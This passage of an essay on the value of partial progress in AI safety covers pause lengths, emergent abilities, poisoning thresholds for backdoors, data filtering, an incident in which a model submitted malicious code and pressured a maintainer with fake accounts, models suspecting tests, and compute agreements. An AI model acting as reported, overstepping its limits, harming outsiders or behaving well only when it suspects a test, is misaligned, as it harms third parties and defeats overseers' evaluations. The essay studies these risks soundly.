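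To show the effect of a threshold, we can replace the steady growth of S with a step. Research then has no effect on the risk until it reaches some total, at which point it removes the risk entirely. In the third column below, everyone knows that reaching this total takes 24 months. In the last column, nobody knows how long it takes, and the time is equally likely to fall within each doubling between 3 and 192 months.

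| Research before development resumes | Steady accumulation | Step at 24 months | Step at an unknown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 56% | 75% | 63% |
| 12 months | 39% | 75% | 50% |
| 24 months | 16% | 0% | 38% |
| 48 months | 2% | 0% | 25% |

As with the mathematician's conjecture, the expected return is smooth because we don't know where the step is. The last column therefore looks much more like steady accumulation than like the step it comes from.

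A pause also has costs, such as the medical advances it postpones and the chance that a less careful rival takes the lead. Suppose people regard each month of delay as being as bad as one, two or three extra percentage points of risk, and have to choose the length of the pause in advance. The best choice is then:

| Cost of each month of delay | Steady accumulation | Step at 24 months | Step at 48 months | Step at an unknown point |
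|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 27 months | 24 months | 48 months | 18 months |
| 2 points | 17 months | 24 months | no pause | 9 months |
| 3 points | 8 months | 24 months | no pause | no pause |

If the benefits of safety work accumulate steadily, a higher cost of pausing shortens the best pause. If they arrive all at once at a known time, the best length stays the same until the cost gets too high, then drops to zero. A government that expects steady accumulation should therefore accept a compromise of 12 months, but one that expects all the benefits to arrive at 24 months should reject it unless it expects to extend the pause later.

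This could matter soon, because the available time may be short. By AI Futures Project's estimate, which Gan uses as a deadline, the leading country could stop for roughly a year before its closest rival drew level. If that limits a pause to 12 months, neither of the known steps justifies any pause, but steady accumulation still justifies one of 8 to 12 months. (The limit would change if the rival also agreed to pause.)

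Smaller delays are already under discussion. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and has committed Anthropic to try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates how much such measures would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The last row below instead gives the delay to AI with dangerous capabilities. The right-hand column is based on the assumption that each month of delay brings a month of safety research at the usual rate.

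| Measure | Estimated delay | Risk with steady accumulation, starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months | 59% to 64% |
| Waiting period of 14 days throughout | 4 weeks | 72% |
| Delaying one large training run by 6 weeks | 2 to 3 days | just under 75% |

If there is a step at 24 months, none of these measures lowers the risk by itself, but combined with other delays they could supply the last few months needed to reach it. The step could also come much earlier. *Success without dignity* argues that people have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research field working on the problem essentially doesn't grow. If so, a fairly short pause might be enough.

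Every column also assumes that people use the time for productive research. In Gan's model, slowing AI down can increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing, because people then spend longer with dangerous systems. In that case, a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety work raises the risk by about five points. So the length of a pause measures partial effort, but does not by itself show how much of the goal anyone has achieved.

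### Thresholds that come from a rule

A regulator can create a threshold even where safety knowledge accumulates smoothly. Gan studies a rule that caps the hazard at 0.049 a month. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the most capable system in the model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. To comply, researchers must raise safety knowledge, S, by about 4.05, the natural log of that ratio. This takes at least 17.2 months, even if a lab devotes all its computing power to safety.

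After half that time, the same system would have a hazard of about 0.37 a month. The lab would fail the test, because that is more than seven times the limit, but research would already have removed 87% of the hazard. The threshold is like the one Barrett and Dannenberg wrote into their game. It may be a sensible rule, since a clear limit is easier to enforce than a vague duty to improve, but missing it would not prove that a lab's safety work had been wasted.

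### What would favour one form over the other

The most direct evidence would come from holding an AI system's capability fixed, varying the amount of safety work, and counting serious failures on tests that the developers did not train it to pass. If knowledge accumulates steadily, each equal amount of work should cut failures by the same proportion. At the calibrated rate, 1,000 failures would fall to about 600 after six months' worth of work, 360 after 12 months' worth and 210 after 18 months' worth. If there is a step, the count should stay close to 1,000 through most of the work and then drop sharply.

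Researchers would have to repeat the test on stronger systems to learn how much of the improvement carries over. A method that removes 90% of failures in one generation of models, then 80% and 70% in the next two, is becoming less effective but is still useful. A method that instead works equally well for several generations and then fails completely would support Yudkowsky's concern about the change in conditions.

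A smooth decline in failures would be weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. An AI might recognise the tests and behave well only during them, so that the count falls while the hazard stays the same. And if a system can fail in a hundred ways, each with its own threshold, the total will fall smoothly as researchers fix one after another, hiding the individual thresholds. That total is a good guide to safety if each remaining flaw adds a little to the chance of catastrophe. But if any one flaw is enough for a capable AI to take over, safety could fail to improve until researchers have fixed them all.

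## Experiments on AI models: apparent thresholds and partly cleaned training data

Retraining an AI model is much easier than rerunning a malaria campaign. Researchers can train dozens of models that differ only in size or in the amount of bad training data, and so measure parts of a benefit curve directly. The results still depend on how researchers score the models, because a scoring rule can create an apparent threshold, much as the choice of logarithm may have done in the Bangladeshi data.

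### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, seemed to gain some abilities all at once. The smaller models in a series scored near zero on a task such as four-digit addition, while a much larger one did well. Researchers called these "emergent abilities", and some worried that dangerous abilities might also arise without warning.

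*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to how the tests were scored. Many gave credit only for answers that were right in every part. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 30 steps | Chance that all 30 are right | Chance that all 300 are right |
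|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% | 74% |

A model that improves from 80% to 90% accuracy per step makes half as many mistakes, but its score on the 30-step task barely rises. Improving from 95% to 99% raises the score by more than 50 percentage points. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model with 80% accuracy per step would score exactly zero on a hundred such tasks about 88% of the time.

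Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the largest of which had 500 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest. When they rescored the same answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong symbols instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. When they counted only fully correct answers but used many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also reviewed BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of 39 scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They then produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported sudden abilities, by choosing a suitable score.

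### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later found jumps that did not disappear. It tracked models through training by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Scores on two sets of exam questions began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level, even when the scores were continuous, such as the probability that a model gave to the correct answer.

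*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differed only in the random choices made during training. On an addition task, the results fell into two clusters, again even with a continuous score. Averaging over many such models could hide the gap between the clusters, as with the hundred villages. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length, changed abruptly together.

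The BIG-Bench review's formula for identifying emergence can miss a clear jump in performance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, illustrates this with an invented case in which four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula divides the total improvement, 85 points, by the median improvement from one model to the next, 10 points. The result, 8.5, is too low to count as emergence, even though the score rises by 70 points at the last step.

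So some of the reported thresholds were artefacts and others probably were not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. A good first test is whether the jump persists under a different metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also suggests checking whether it persists across different questions and prompts, and whether researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that would explain it.

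A smooth measure isn't necessarily the right one, however. A translation with one wrong word in thirty is still useful, but a payment fails if one digit of the account number is wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar point, that the dispute is partly about what a score means for real mastery of a task. Where people need every step to be right, the strict score is the benefit curve, even though it turns smooth progress into a sudden jump.

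That curve may rise before the end. Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy per step and the goal is to remove all its mistakes. On the 30-step task, removing half of them brings 18% of the benefit and removing nine-tenths brings 73%. On the 300-step task, removing nine-tenths brings only 5%, so the goal is much closer to indivisible on the longer task. The calculation assumes mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them. If they cluster in a few hard problems, or if the model checks its work, partial improvements are worth more.

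### Counting poisoned documents

Developers can partly achieve the goal of keeping harmful material out of training data by removing some of it. One kind is poison, which means documents that an attacker plants to make a model misbehave whenever a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Researchers call this hidden response a backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment on poisoning a model's initial training. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger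 phrase.

The backdoor worked at all four sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the largest models, which had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

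A filter can therefore remove nearly all the planted documents and still not prevent the backdoor. Suppose an attacker has planted 100,000 documents and 250 are enough for the backdoor. A filter that removes 99% of these 100,000 leaves 1,000, four times as many as the attacker needs. The filter has no benefit until it removes more than 99.75%, so its benefit curve is nearly as flat as the bridge's.

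But developers rarely know how many poisoned documents there are, and this uncertainty smooths the expected return on filtering, as it did for research problems of unknown difficulty. In the last column below, the number before filtering is equally likely to fall within each doubling between 100 and 100,000.

| Share removed | Documents left out of 100,000 | Does the backdoor work? | Chance that it fails if the original number is unknown |
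|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | Yes | 13% |
| 50% | 50,000 | Yes | 23% |
| 90% | 10,000 | Yes | 47% |
| 99% | 1,000 | Yes | 80% |
| 99.9% | 100 | No | 100% |

An imperfect filter also forces an attacker to plant more documents. If the filter removes 99% of them, the attacker has to plant about 25,000 to be left with 250. The relevant number is how many documents remain for each backdoor. If the 100,000 documents served 400 different backdoors, with 250 documents each, a filter that removed 60% would leave about 100 for each, which was too few in the experiments.

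Souly and colleagues tested only three quantities of poisoned documents in these models, so they can't tell how sharp the threshold is. A backdoor might strengthen gradually between 100 and 250 documents. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. A developer who can't find the last poisoned documents may therefore still be able to reduce the damage.

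### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Developers also filter training data to keep models ignorant of dangerous subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats from the training text. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This took out about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a final phase. A weaker filter used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final phase, and removed about 5% of that phase's data.

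The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about those subjects, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

Scoring could have distorted this result too. The standard test has four options per question, and choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. A model that knew none of the material but had learned this trick would look as if the filter had removed only part of its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

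Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) got a more partial result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their filter, which targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed a third of a model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities. How much this helps depends on what a malicious user needs. If a project takes 30 correct steps and the user can't check any of them, cutting the model's accuracy per step from 99% to 95% cuts the chance of success from 74% to 21%. A user who can look up the missing steps loses much less. O'Brien's filtered models could answer questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and none of the defences tested held up against further training combined with supplied passages.

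The effects of filtering training data hold up better in some kinds of model than in others. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the data for protein models was effective and selective, but that the effects did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. Scale AI and its research partners had also found that filtered biological models may retain harmful knowledge that others can recover. As with malaria, the value of a partial gain depends on whether it lasts.

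These studies don't show the whole curve, because O'Brien's two filters both removed most of the relevant documents. The curve may be more gradual than for backdoors. A backdoor is a single association that a model can learn from a few hundred documents, while knowledge of a subject consists of many facts, and a model can learn only some of them from each document the filter misses. Researchers could test this by training models after removing 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the documents on a subject.

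### When clean data makes poison stronger

Researchers have varied the share of bad data more often in fine-tuning, where each experiment is cheaper, with differing results. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. Rando and Tramèr found that an attacker who poisoned less than about 5% of the human preference data used in training could not create a backdoor that worked for all harmful requests. Schrodi and colleagues studied models that pick up a preference from another model's apparently unrelated output, and found that taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased model nearly eliminated the effect. In both cases, a developer would gain a great deal without removing all the bad data.

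Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none that didn't. More training on the lists written for Michael alone had no such effect.

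Similar things happened in other settings:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Trained on poisoned examples | Trained on poisoned and clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads other handwritten digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that in the poisoned lists, Michael's name and the number task always occur together. Training then links German mostly to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation, so the habit doesn't show. The clean lists contain the task without any influence from German, which leaves the name as the only thing that predicts it. They put this into a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor:

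L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + N))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones of the same kind. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task, and c its resistance to linking the behaviour to the name. If there are 5,000 poisoned examples, and a and c have illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, L is 3% without clean data, 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000.

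Partly cleaning a dataset can therefore be worse than not cleaning it at all. When Clarke and colleagues held the total at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest (at 59%) when 30% of them were poisoned, and absent when all or none were. A developer who started with the fully poisoned set and replaced 70% of it with clean examples would create a backdoor, and replacing the rest would only remove it again.

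Most developers are not in that position, because poison normally makes up a tiny share of training data, well below the peak, so removing more of it should help or at least do no harm. The danger is greater in fine-tuning, when a developer mixes one suspect source with clean examples of the same task. Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and an even smaller image classifier, and the increase in misaligned answers was modest. Their results don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues, whose models always trained on clean examples along with the poison. Clarke and colleagues also found a minimum amount of poison, about 500 examples for one model trained with 100,000 clean ones.

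### Replaying a real incident

Cleaner data is useful only if it leads to better behaviour, which researchers can measure directly. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a simulated network with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

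Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for UK AISI in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, if asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16, so anyone judging only by its answers would have wrongly concluded that the extra information was working. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs.

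The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
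| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |

Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, while OpenAI's attacked more with each release. Because an attack involves several stages, counting only completed attacks is another pass-or-fail score. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have zeros in the table, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack without trying to deliver it, while Opus 5.5 never reached that stage. GPT-5.5 might therefore do more damage where the obstacles are smaller.

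Anthropic's later models also wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack less often if it believed its targets were real, since in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

Suspicion of a test could explain a very low attack rate on its own only if the model were suspicious in nearly every run. If a model never attacked when it suspected a test and attacked in 60% of other runs (Mythos 5's overall rate), it would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs for its overall rate to fall to 1%. If it suspected one in half of them, the rate would still be 30%. Near-universal suspicion is possible, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Mythos 5 raised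 the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45% of the time. Researchers could learn more by making the scenarios gradually more realistic and checking whether attacks become more common as suspicion falls.

If the improvement disappears whenever a model believes its actions are real, it isn't partial safety, because it is missing when people need it. A model that suspected a test even in ordinary use might behave well for the wrong reason, but only until something convinced it that its actions were real.

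If the improvement is real, its value depends on the kind of harm. When each attack does separate, repairable harm, cutting the attack rate from 60% to 1% prevents about 98% of the damage. But a model that attacks in 1% of runs has only a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without an attack, by the same arithmetic as for the 300-step task. Even at Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, the chance is about 41%. If a single attack could do irreversible harm, as in the argument about the first critical try, most of the benefit would come only from reducing the rate much further.

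## AI safeguards that only some parties adopt

Several companies in more than one country now build highly capable AI, and some will adopt a given safeguard years after others, or not at all. The value of partial adoption depends on how the parties' efforts combine. One country that falls behind can set back a polio campaign everywhere, whereas a factory that cuts its own smoke makes the air cleaner whatever its neighbours do.

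### The sum, the weakest and the best

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each party provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as with a chain in which each person makes one link. Under a best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, as when several teams pursue one prize and a single success is enough for everybody. Suppose three parties contribute 2, 5 and 9 units:

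| Rule | What the group gets | If the smallest contributor adds 1 | If the largest contributor adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Hirshleifer showed that people neglect a public good less when the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone (the weakest-link rule) than when contributions add up, and more when only the largest contribution counts (the best-shot rule). Anyone who holds back in a weakest-link group reduces their own benefit, while everyone in a best-shot group can wait for somebody else to succeed. Experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this pattern. So a goal that needs everybody gives a reason to take part to those who value the result, but not to a developer that doesn't believe in the danger.

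AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, used a similar classification and gave asteroid defence as an example of a single best effort. Its list also includes mutual restraint, where countries have to refrain from something, such as acquiring nuclear weapons. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts parts of AI safety into these kinds of categories. It classes shared standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI as a weakest-link problem, and a breakthrough in formally verifying AI systems as a single best effort.

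The same goal can also change type between discovery and adoption. Only one team needs to discover a reliable alignment method, but every developer of a dangerous system may then have to use it.

### An accident at any of three developers

Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and their accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If one developer makes its models completely safe, the chance falls to 19%. It falls to 10% if two do so, and to zero if all three do. Two developers can remove 63% of the risk without the third, and the first to act lowers it by about 8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 10 points from the last.

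This result depends on the accidents being independent. If all three developers rely on the same flawed method, and it would fail for all of them in the same circumstances, the overall risk starts at 10% and stays there until the last of them fixes the flaw.

The size of the risk matters too:

| Risk from each unsafe developer | No adopters | One adopter | Two adopters | Three adopters | Share of the benefit from two adopters |
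|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 19% | 10% | 0% | 63% |
| 50% | 88% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 43% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

In the bottom row, a single careless developer makes catastrophe very likely, so the goal is close to all-or-nothing even though the accidents are still independent. People who think any company's superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal therefore have good reason to see little value in partial adoption, while those who put the risk at 10% per developer should see a lot of value in it.

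### Users who can go elsewhere

Safeguards against misuse have a further problem, because malicious users can choose whose model to use. If 1,000 attempts at misuse are spread evenly over three equally capable models, a developer that adopts a perfect safeguard blocks every attempt on its own model, but some of the blocked users switch to a developer without one.

| Share of blocked users who switch | Attempts prevented by one adopter | By two adopters | By three adopters |
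|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 667 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 167 | 333 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 33 | 67 | 1,000 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

If s is the share of misusers who would switch to a developer without the safeguard, and q is the share of developers that adopt it, the safeguard provides (1 − s) · q of its full benefit until every developer has adopted it, and then 100%. Smallpox eradication had a benefit curve of the same form, where s was the share of the benefit that depended on finishing. The most useful thing to know about a misuse safeguard is therefore s, which is probably low for impulsive users and high for a group that has spent months planning an attack.

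Partial adoption helps more than the table suggests if the developer without the safeguard has a weaker model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from a type of attack as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm per success. Suppose each of 1,000 attempts has a 20% chance of success with the best models and a 12% chance with the weaker one. Even if every blocked user switches to the weaker model, successful attacks fall from 200 to 120. If its developer is six months behind, this benefit lasts about six months for each new ability, which may give defenders time to prepare.

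Adopters also have to choose between a strict safeguard that only some developers will accept and a weaker one that all will. Suppose the weaker version halves the risk of an accident at each developer and stops half of malicious users, whichever developer they try. The strict version is better for accidents, since the total risk is 10% if two developers are perfectly safe and the third is unchanged, but 14% if all three halve their risk. For misuse, the weaker version prevents 500 attempts, and the strict version prevents fewer if more than a quarter of blocked users switch to the third developer. A negotiator should therefore be more willing to weaken a safeguard to gain adopters when the aim is to prevent misuse than when it is to prevent accidents.

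AI companies often describe safety in weakest-link terms. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's statement that its framework will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI assesses a model's "marginal risk", which depends on what other developers do. Both positions make sense when the risk comes from a user who can switch freely between models, but not when it comes from independent accidents. A company under commercial pressure also has an obvious motive to believe that its safeguards are useless until its rivals adopt them.

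Companies' safety commitments differ. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by the evaluator METR, which found that nine of 12 published safety policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eight set conditions for halting development. The count doesn't measure what these commitments have prevented.

### Parties that leave and parties that join

A rule can also lead developers to move their work to places with lighter rules. Blomquist and colleagues warn of this "regulatory flight" but don't estimate how common it is. The danger is easy to overstate. Suppose a rule covers 60% of all AI activity and halves the risk from that activity. If nothing moves, total risk falls by 30%. If a fifth of the covered activity leaves, total risk still falls by 24%. The activity that leaves would have to become three times as dangerous as it was before the rule to cancel the benefit.

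Rivals that stay put may also respond. In Gan's model of three competing labs, each puts half its computing power into making AI more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops doing this, the others cut their share to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three almost stopped, it would fall to 6%. Gan concludes that one lab's restraint "achieves much less than a common rule". That is true, but one lab still achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that all three would achieve together, close to the 33% it would achieve if the reduction were proportional to the number of labs.

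The result arises partly because the model adds up the labs' hazards, and the rivals' response depends on assumptions about the commercial prize for arriving first. In the baseline, rivals do not respond when one lab slows down slightly, but with a different prize they would speed up. A voluntary promise to slow down would also fail in the model, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

Early adopters can also draw others in by showing that a safeguard is affordable or by making access to their market conditional on it. Suppose two of three developers adopt a misuse safeguard and every blocked user switches to the third, so the immediate benefit is zero. If their example raises the chance that the third will join by 30 percentage points, the expected benefit is 30% of the full benefit. Blomquist and colleagues point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety rules began at local or national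 level and later contributed to international standards. But those are all successes, and a fair test would also count the national rules that never spread.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two rival firms and shows how the prospect of a future race can also give both a reason to hold back now.

### Keeping model weights from thieves

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for weights, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. In the table below, each class has a 10% chance of stealing an unprotected model, and each level stops every attacker it is meant to stop. Both assumptions are invented for illustration.

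| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop, besides those above | Chance that somebody steals the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 41% |
| 1 | Amateurs | 34% |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 27% |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 19% |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 10% |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 0% |

Against one class of attacker, the benefit curve is a step. A developer worried only about a foreign intelligence agency gains little by moving from level 1 to level 2. Over all the classes together, each level removes part of the risk, so stopping at level 3 is far from useless. (The steps would be uneven if some attackers were more active than others, or more dangerous once they had the model.)

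Keeping a capability away from criminals is closer to a weakest-link goal when several developers have similar models. If two companies reach level 4 and a third stays at level 2, a criminal syndicate can steal the third company's model. The syndicate would then have that capability even though the other two companies had protected their own secrets. Theft is also hard to reverse, because the thief can make copies.

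*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses tamper-resistant hardware that would let governments check how AI chips are being used, and shows how much the tolerable gap in coverage depends on the goal. A cheat would have to compromise a large number of chips to train a powerful model in secret, but might need to compromise only one device to take a finished model out of the system.

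They suggest that inspectors thoroughly test a random one in every thousand devices. If someone has slipped compromised devices into production, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is:

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

Inspectors who check a sample of chips can still enforce a limit on large training runs even if they miss a few, but their checks give almost no protection against a thief who needs only one chip.

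### An agreement to halt superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025.

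Scher and colleagues write that an effective halt "must extend to all countries", but their own estimates suggest that a smaller agreement would still gain time. The right-hand column below applies the earlier hazard model, in which safety knowledge accumulates steadily, to the time gained.

| Who halts | Time before someone else catches up | Risk, starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | about 6 months | 56% |
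| The United States and China | perhaps 2 years | 16% |
| Every country | as long as the agreement holds | keeps falling |

On these figures, two countries out of nearly 200 would secure most of the benefit, because those two do most frontier AI development. But the calculation assumes that whoever catches up will use the safety knowledge others have built up, and that two years of research is useful. The second assumption may be false if alignment is indivisible, since Scher and colleagues think the necessary work could take decades.

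The time gained by a halt is uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also puts the follower six months behind, but uses AI Futures Project's estimate that it would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped. In the model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source disappears as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

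These catch-up times shorten during a pause if both sides keep installing chips. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so by month 24 a follower that secretly resumed development could catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The other side would have less time to respond, so deterring a breach would take more monitoring. Voluntary cooperation remains worthwhile until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. An agreement between two equally advanced countries holds only if a cheater would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage.

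The dates come from assumed national payoffs, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is more believable because it requires only growing stocks of chips and a rival that could use them in secret. Limiting new chips as well as training runs could therefore help. Without limits on new chips, an agreement to pause training is like controlling malaria by spraying, because its members have to keep working to maintain their gains.

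Acting alone could even be harmful. In Gan's calibration, with the follower racing ahead, two domestic rules lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the global chance. One is a monthly ceiling on risk, and the other is a delay before companies use new models for research, much like the waiting period Amodei proposed. Both slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Rules that reserve computing power for other uses spread the delay more evenly. The calibration also assumes that the follower's safety research is only half as productive, so the result warns of risks from timing and rivals but doesn't show that going first is harmful in general.

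Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once and suggest building up to it in stages. Some early steps may have almost no value if the later ones never follow. A register of AI chips, for example, wouldn't slow AI training by itself. But it would let governments begin a halt sooner, so it is worth building if there is a reasonable chance that they will want one.

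In a similar proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further and say that the parts are useless separately. They want a "pause button" made of limits built into chips, systems for tracing chips, and laws. They compare these to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if someone removes one. They argue that rules without enforcement are ignored and that enforcement without verification invites secret violations.

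This supports the claim for a determined cheat but not for a company that obeys the law. A legal limit on training, with no special hardware, would restrain large public companies, which have shareholders, auditors and employees who might report violations. If those companies are at the frontier, the legal limit alone could delay dangerous systems, at least until a less scrupulous developer caught up. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the hardware limits are not ready for use, so it matters a lot whether governments can start without them.

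### Rules already in place

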